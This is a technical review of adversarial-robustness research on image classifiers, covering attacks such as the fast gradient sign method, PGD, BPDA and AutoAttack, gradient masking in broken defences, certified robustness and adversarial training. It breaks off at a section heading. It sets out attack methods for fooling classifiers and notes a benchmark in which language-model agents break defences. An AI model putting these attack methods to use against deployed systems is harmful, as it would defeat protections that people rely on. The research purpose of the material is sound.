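# Adversarial robustness research and generalisation: attacks, defences and changes to the learning problem

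## Adversarial examples, generalisation and the question at issue

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person's answer would not change. In the standard case, an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then makes some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker, by amounts that nobody would notice, and the classifier gives a different label, often with high confidence. Spammers and malware writers had been evading learned filters for years, but the subject became a large field only after 2013. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls that machine-vision systems had usually made mistakes until then. Once networks began to match people on several image benchmarks, a mistake on an easy picture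 looked strange.

Researchers have often responded to such failures by changing the training images, the quantity that training minimises, or the task itself. New tests have then revealed new failures. Researchers disagree about how much each change achieves beyond the test that prompted it.

### What training optimises

A neural network computes its answer from the pixel values and from a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ gives a penalty that is large when the network assigns the correct label a low probability. Training looks for parameters that make the average penalty over the $N$ training images small:

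$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, that is, how much the penalty would change if each parameter moved a little. Training repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The developers then run the finished network on images they held back from training, and the share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy.

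This test assumes that training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution ("i.i.d."), an assumption that Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, puts at the centre of the problem. Where the assumption holds, clean accuracy is a good estimate of accuracy on further images from the same source, but it is an average and can hide a rare failure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs one time in a billion. An attacker does not sample at random and can make that failure occur every time.

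A high score also doesn't show which rule the network has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with toy pictures of stars and moons, in which each shape's position happens to correlate with its class. A classifier could sort them by shape, by number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position, and all three rules do equally well on held-out pictures of the same kind. A standard network trained on the set used position. Telling the rules apart requires pictures that break the coincidence. For instance, counting white pixels fails when the sizes of the shapes are randomised. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the more general point that preferring the simplest rule that fits the data is sound within the training distribution but can favour a shortcut over the intended rule outside it.

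### Tiny changes that carry over between networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a neural network, so they approximated it by using a general-purpose optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, a well-known network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), labelled every photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after changes that the eye can hardly detect.

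Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy from near-perfect to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely legible, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

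The altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, and altered test images to fool the first network. The second network misclassified 26.2% of these images and the third misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2 to 3% for images with random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the error rate for noise of that size stayed below 3%.

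This kind of transfer is evidence against the explanation that adversarial examples come from quirks each network learns from its own training sample. Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well could misclassify images very close to nearly every test image. They guessed that adversarial examples form pockets of extremely low probability, packed as densely as the rational numbers among the reals, so random sampling never finds one even though one is always nearby.

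### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler account, which begins with a model much simpler than a deep network. It scores an image by a weighted sum: multiply each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and add up the products. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. Raising a pixel that has a positive weight raises the score, and so does lowering a pixel that has a negative weight. The most damaging change therefore moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, in whichever direction its weight dictates: $\eta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Each pixel then adds $\epsilon |w_i|$ to the score, and all $n$ of them together add

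$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \eta_i \;=\; \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| \;=\; \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$ however large the image is, but the change in the score grows with $n$.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values. Let $\epsilon$ be 1/255, a single brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and let the weights average 0.01 in size. Changing one value by $\epsilon$ shifts the score by about 0.00004, but changing all of them, each in the direction that raises the score, shifts it by about 5.9. In a two-class model with a logistic output, this attack would raise a score of −3 to 2.9, and the probability of the second class from 5% to 95%. If the attacker chose each direction by tossing a coin, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by only about 0.015.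 This example assumes that the average weight stays fixed as the image grows. If the weights instead shrank in inverse proportion to the number of pixels, larger images would not make the model more vulnerable.

Deep networks are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they nevertheless behave much like one in the neighbourhood of any given image, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels then takes the place of the weights, and the same reasoning yields the fast gradient sign method:

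$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Backpropagation can compute this gradient just as it computes the one for the parameters, so making an adversarial example takes only one gradient computation. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a maxout network (a type of neural network) misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change that large is visible, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, a smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

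The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in another. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by giving adversarial examples made for the maxout network to a plain linear classifier. When both models misclassified an example, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time.

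The linear explanation has held up less well than the fast gradient sign method. The method's success shows that a crude linear estimate points in a harmful direction, which can be true even when the network is not close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that consist of many exactly linear pieces. It found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that moving in the attack's direction crosses more breaks between pieces than moving in a random direction. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, describe a rival account, widely accepted by then, in which natural images occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and adversarial examples lie off it.

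A single step is also a weak way to maximise the loss. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a version that takes many small steps and, after each one, clips the image so that no pixel strays more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this procedure under its general name, projected gradient descent (PGD), and ran it from many random starting points:

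$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps, and later steps can move it back if the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starts around each test image they examined and found many different altered images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and they used the same search in training as the inner part of a min–max objective.

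### Threat models and robust accuracy

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that errors on barely altered inputs raise two separate questions, namely how a model behaves outside its sample and whether bad actors could exploit the errors. For either question, a claim of robustness must set limits on the attacker, who could otherwise replace the picture with another. A threat model states those limits by specifying what the attacker may change, wants and knows. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. A white-box attacker knows the model and its defence completely. This is the usual assumption, because security engineers do not trust a method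 that works only while it stays secret. A black-box attacker can at most send queries, and may have to rely on adversarial examples that transfer from another network. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that success rates measured under different threat models are not comparable.

For images, the attacker is usually restricted to a norm ball, the set of all images whose distance from the original is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. In the $L_\infty$ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and 8/255 of the brightness range is a common budget. In the $L_2$ norm, it is the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Labelling every attacked image by hand would be slow and expensive, so researchers assume the original's label still applies, and they keep the balls small because this assumption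 is safe only for small changes. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow called the norm ball the field's "drosophila", a subject for basic research that is "not relevant for most practical purposes".

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. Nobody can usually compute the worst permitted change to every image, so the reported figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. The attack chooses only the changes, while the starting images are still drawn at random from the test set. Goodfellow pointed out in 2019 that a real attacker may choose the starting images too. If a fixed classifier has a 2% error rate on ordinary images, an attacker needs about 50 tries on average to find a mistake. Resubmitting that image for the rest of a 10,000-image session raises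 the total error rate to about 99.5%.

### Three senses of generalisation

Generalisation means performance on inputs that were absent from training, which can be of three kinds. Ordinary test images are new images from the same source as the training set, and clean accuracy measures performance on them. Shifted images differ from the training set for reasons other than an attack, such as fog, a new camera or a different collection of photographs. The third kind is images altered by attacks that were not used in training. These attacks differ from those used in training to varying degrees. They may search the same norm ball more thoroughly, use a larger budget or a different norm, or make a change, such as a rotation or a sticker, that no small norm ball contains.

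Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others. Borji (2022) notes in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that even among shifted images, networks trained on one kind of noise cope with that kind but fail on others that resemble it. Stutz and colleagues showed that resistance to attack and ordinary generalisation need not improve together. They modelled the manifold of natural images for several small collections and found that standard attacks leave it almost at right angles. When they forced an attack to stay on the manifold, it made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, and resistance to these attacks rose with ordinary test accuracy. More training data improved both but made no difference to resistance against standard attacks.

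### The recurring sequence and two views of it

Research on these failures has followed a recurring sequence. Networks do well on a test, and someone devises a harder one on which they fail. Researchers then change the objective, the data or the task so that training covers the failure, scores on the harder test rise, and another test follows. In an early round, Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method into training. A maxout network's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on ordinary digits also fell slightly. Attacks that took several steps then broke networks trained in this way. *Position* (2025) calls the pattern a "game of cat-and-mouse". In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow said that a defender who moves second can train on the attack and usually wins, whereas one who moves first faces an attacker who adapts.

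On one view, each round removes a real defect and teaches something general. Goodfellow's lecture compares the networks to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. A test that exposes such a trick is a step towards a model that has learned the intended task. Mądry, in the lecture slides *Machine Learning*, calls adversarial robustness a "framework for making our models better" and likens the adversary to a human critic. *ironing out the squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws an optimistic conclusion from the change of objective. If the problem requires correct answers throughout a ball around each image, a network that solves it has no adversarial examples of that size, and larger networks and more computation may overcome the remaining difficulty. Virtual adversarial training, a technique that came out of research on adversarial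 robustness, also performed best in a thorough comparison of methods for learning from partly labelled data. Carlini and colleagues defend the artificial limits as a minimum, because a network that fails inside a norm ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, even though success inside it guarantees nothing outside.

The opposing view is that each round fits the network to the latest test. Some of the best early testimony for it comes from Goodfellow, who had hoped that a simple method would do well both inside the norm ball and on inputs that are harder to score. But by 2018 the best results came from optimising the benchmark measure directly, and the resulting defences did not generalise beyond the ball. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports the same limit. Adversarial training, which means training on the worst permitted version of each image,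 still holds up against attacks designed to defeat it, but the protection does not transfer from one threat model to another. Borji calls the bounded formulation itself contrived and argues that it has kept researchers working on types of network that may be unable to solve the problem. Wei Dai, replying to the LessWrong post, suspected that adversarial training makes a network rely less on certain features but leaves the underlying fault in place.

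Theory does not settle whether adversarial examples can be avoided. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews a proof that they are inevitable in high dimensions, even for a perfect classifier, if images spread over the whole cube of possible pixel values without dense concentrations. It also reviews a proof that they are avoidable if each class is sufficiently localised. Natural photographs seem closer to the localised case, and Borji remarks that human vision is already both robust and accurate. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) judges that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after a decade of work.

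The two views predict different things. If a change in training has removed a general defect, a network trained against small pixel changes should also make fewer errors on larger changes, rotated or foggy images, and other inputs that its training never covered. Its remaining mistakes should also look more like a person's. If training has only fitted the test, the gain should stop near the limits of what training covered. Both views predict higher robust accuracy against the attack used in training, so only tests on other kinds of input can distinguish between them.

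## Image-classifier defences that fell to better attacks

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a defence can raise the measured figure by obstructing the attack without fixing the network's errors. In the cases below, a better attack later lowered that figure.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation looked like one of the strongest early defences. It changes how a network turns its raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Before the usual conversion, each logit $Z_i$ is divided by a constant $T$, the temperature:

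$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The developers train one network at a high temperature and record the probabilities it gives each training image, for instance 80% "seven" and 20% "one". They then train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature, and run this second network at $T = 1$. They hoped that softer labels would stop the network from overfitting and so remove its blind spots. On MNIST, the success rate of the attack used in the original tests fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$. In July 2016, two of the developers reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

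That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified an existing attack, mainly by shrinking the logits before converting them to probabilities. The modified attack produced a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

A month later, in a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why the earlier attacks had failed. A network trained at $T = 100$ learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual, because the formula for the class probabilities divides them by 100. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and to 482 in the distilled one. At $T = 1$ the logits are no longer divided, so the predicted class gets a probability so close to 1 that the computer nearly always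 rounds the gradient of the loss to zero.

Their new attacks avoid the probabilities altogether. To push an image towards a wrong class $t$, the $L_2$ version searches for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The function $f$ falls as the logit of class $t$ rises relative to the highest of the others. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to producing the wrong label relative to keeping the change small, and $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the logit of class $t$ must exceed the others. These attacks succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation made the necessary changes somewhat larger. With a randomly chosen target class, the average $L_2$ distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but a distance of 0.60 still typically changes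 each value by under three brightness steps out of 255. Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail almost completely, but it made no difference to the distance these attacks needed on MNIST (the correlation was −0.05).

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, with $\kappa$ high enough for that network to be very confident in the wrong class, and nearly all of them transferred to the distilled network. Dividing the logits by $T$ made other attacks work again but not the fast gradient sign method, and this difference remained unexplained.

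### How a gradient can vanish while the errors remain

A classifier whose input is a single pixel can show the effect. It labels a pixel of brightness $x$ "light" if $x$ is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, and its logit for "light" exceeds its logit for "dark" by $m = 20(x - 0.5)$. A pixel of brightness 0.6 has $m = 2$, so the classifier gives "light" a probability of 88%. The slope of the loss there is about −2.4, from which an attacker can tell that darkening the pixel will raise the loss.

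Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves every pixel's label unchanged, because the boundary is still at 0.5. At $x = 0.6$, however, $m$ is now 200 and the slope of the loss is roughly $-3 \times 10^{-84}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the loss therefore does not move, and the evaluator counts the pixel as robust, although darkening it to 0.49 still flips the label. An attack that follows $m$ instead, which has a slope of 2,000, finds the error at once.

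Rounding has a similar effect. If the classifier first rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth, its output changes in steps, and the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. An attacker can instead follow the slope of a straight line drawn through the steps. Researchers call these effects gradient masking. A masked network may be exactly as vulnerable as before, but attacks that rely on the masked gradient won't find the vulnerability.

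### Nine defences in 2018

After distillation fell, defenders tested against stronger attacks, but the same problem returned in new forms. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts that Carlini and Wagner also evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's authors had set.

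Thermometer encoding was among the six. Its designers, Goodfellow among them, wanted to break the near-linearity that he had blamed for adversarial examples. They replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding seemed to give 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the encoding changes in steps, so its gradient is useless for finding attacks. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Robust accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training gave without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that one.

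Other defences used randomness. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Its designers judged an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A further group of defences used a long computation to clean the image before classifying it, and gradients shrank or exploded on the way back through its steps. The attackers again substituted a simpler function when computing the gradient.

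The attacks did not lower the claims of the two remaining defences. Both were forms of adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking that a defender can check for. Something is wrong if a one-step attack does better than one with many steps, or if an attacker who cannot see the network does better than one who can. Random guessing should not find errors that a gradient search misses. A larger perturbation budget should make the attack more successful, and an unlimited one should make it succeed every time. The original results for thermometer encoding showed one of these symptoms. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

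Passing these checks is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a test set. If the designers change the defence afterwards, they need a new attack, just as a developer who tunes a network on the test images needs new images.

### Thirteen more in 2020

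By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether these evaluations were reliable. They chose thirteen varied defences from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and weakened or broke them all using existing techniques. Many defenders had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

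Some of the evaluation mistakes were very simple. One defence combined several networks trained to disagree about the wrong answers. The original evaluation reported 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps instead of 10 then lowered accuracy to 10%, and three repetitions from different starting points lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image far away and works back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

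Another defence trained many networks on different yes-or-no questions and combined their answers as an error-correcting code. The authors reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and took the decline in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence of genuine robustness. That figure is impossible because, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can then be right on more than 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. The false result came from a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code that cancel out mathematically but ruined the gradient when computed.

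The table compares the defenders' own figures with those from later attacks, at a budget of about 8/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm. All the results are for CIFAR-10 except those for random resizing, which are for ImageNet.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | After re-testing | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
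| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the image) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The apparent partial success in the last row is due largely to the underlying network, which had been through a form of adversarial training and already scored 42.5% without the blending. K-Winners-Take-All is the clearest case of deliberate masking. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the image makes the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps.

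Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked and one did not reply. The researchers allow that some versions of the ideas behind the defences might help. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a standard attack that needs no tuning, which would at least catch the common mistakes if defenders kept tuning their own attacks badly. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

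Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout. The new version starts with a large step, checks at set points whether at least three quarters of the recent steps have increased the loss, and if they have not, halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. One version uses the standard loss. The other replaces it with the difference of logits ratio:

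$$\frac{\max_{j \neq y} Z_j - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100 and leaves the loss unchanged, so the trick that protected distilled networks has no effect on it. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that lower the network's score for the right class.

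Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For the 49 that involve no randomness, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. AutoAttack also changed the ranking, and several supposed advances on adversarial training turned out to be less robust. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, whereas the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

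RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made AutoAttack the entry test for new defences. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defended networks, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The lowest accuracy matters because a fixed test can miss errors. On a k-Winners-Take-All network, AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy. Most of its success came from Square Attack, and FAB found nothing. The tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16%, though possibly on a different copy of the network. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, call it a minimal test.

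Even adversarial training can partly mask gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews work showing that TRADES, a popular variant, does so under certain training settings. It also describes a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. This attack was designed for cases in which one term of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the search in a poor direction.

An evaluator may also run a faulty implementation of a good attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same limit on computation. They scored each attack by how close it came, over a range of perturbation budgets, to the best combined result of all the attacks. The improved PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Small differences, such as the number of restarts or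 the choice of loss, often account for such gaps. A developer using the second library could unknowingly overstate a model's robust accuracy.

### Recent claims

Defences have continued to fall to better attacks since AutoAttack became standard. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, proposed a classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It did well against AutoAttack. Changes that fooled it also tended to look like the class the attacker was aiming for, which suggested that it processed images more as people do. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Using standard adaptive techniques, they cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and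 from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

Some defences use a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to clean the input before classifying it. Talluri's review reports that the robustness of these defences collapses once an attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly.

These results bear on the robustness that Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. They built a network from simulated oscillators that pull their neighbours into step, and trained it without adversarial examples, first to predict one altered view of an image from another and then to classify images. It kept 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, and they estimate that training took 358 times less computation than for the leading adversarially trained networks.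 The best earlier figure they cite for a randomised defence is 71.3%, from a diffusion-based defence of the kind just described.

Habibi and colleagues did more checking than many of their predecessors. Accuracy fell steadily as PGD took more steps, and Square Attack was less effective than the gradient-based attacks, as expected if the gradients are informative. But adversarial examples made for an ordinary network, with no access to the new one, reduced accuracy to 70.6%, below the AutoAttack figure. This is one of the warning signs from 2018, and it means that the direct attacks missed some errors. The authors acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. Surviving transferred examples is weak evidence of robustness anyway, since Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time.

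The defence is also fragile. Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy from 86.8% to 92.1% but cut robust accuracy from 76.6% to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the tighter coupling in two dimensions suppresses adversarial changes, but masking that occurs only in the two-dimensional version would produce the same numbers. An attack designed around the oscillators would help decide between these explanations, but the paper uses only general-purpose attacks.

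Such attacks take experts time to develop, but AI agents may come to do this work. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and others, gives a language model the code of a published defence and asks it to produce adversarial examples that break it. In Talluri's summary, the best agent broke 75% of the defences written as clean exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. The gap suggests that making sense of real research code was harder for these models than devising the attack. Newer models have since replaced them, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they do qualify the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

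### Certificates

A mathematical proof can end the contest between attacks and defences for one fixed threat model, because it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give only an upper bound. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the most robust network that Croce and Hein tested kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its developers had already proved that no attack within that budget could reduce its accuracy below 93.32%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.64 percentage points. Exact proofs of this kind require a great deal of computation for larger images and networks.

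Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, works with a network of any size because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets the label "cat" with probability $p$ greater than one half, no change to the original image with an $L_2$ length below

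$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The proof uses the worst possible network. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The share of copies classified as cats falls fastest if a flat boundary separates cats from everything else and the attacker moves straight towards it. The share then drops to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. It falls no further for any other network.

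With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and $R$ is 0.32. After a change of half that length, at least 74% of the noisy copies are still classified as cats. Doubling the noise would double the radius if $p$ stayed the same, but noisier copies are harder to classify, and if $p$ fell to 0.74, the radius would again be about 0.32.

The developers estimate $p$ by sampling because its exact value is unknown, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then $p$ is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.95 for $\sigma = 0.25$. Computing this one certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network.

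The radii are also small compared with the budgets in ordinary tests. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ length of 1.74, more than five times the radius in the example. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for changes shorter than 0.5. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values alters each one by about a third of a brightness step. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* also observes that the certified radius is usually smaller than changes that people cannot see.

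A certificate also depends on the software that issues it, and Talluri's review mentions a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. Even a correct certificate gives no guarantee beyond its radius, which a slight rotation of a photograph can exceed.

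## Training on worst-case images

Adversarial training has outlasted most other defences because it does not rely on hiding gradients from the attacker. It changes the quantity that training minimises. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues had mixed one-step adversarial examples into training, and three years later Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a precise objective. It replaces the loss on each image with the largest loss anywhere in the norm ball around that image:

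$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels, and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no image has a permitted change that fools the network, regardless of which attack is used to search for one. Training against a list of known attacks does not guarantee this.

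The weighted-sum classifier from the linear argument shows how training on worst-case images changes which pixels a classifier uses. The worst permitted change lowers the correct class's score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so each unit of weight on a pixel lowers it by $\epsilon$. Suppose a pixel is slightly brighter in one class, and a unit of weight on it adds 0.01 to the correct score on average. Ordinary training will use that pixel, and thousands of such pixels together can make an accurate classifier. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the worst-case change subtracts about three times as much per unit of weight as the pixel adds, so training on the worst case sets the weight to zero.

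### One training step

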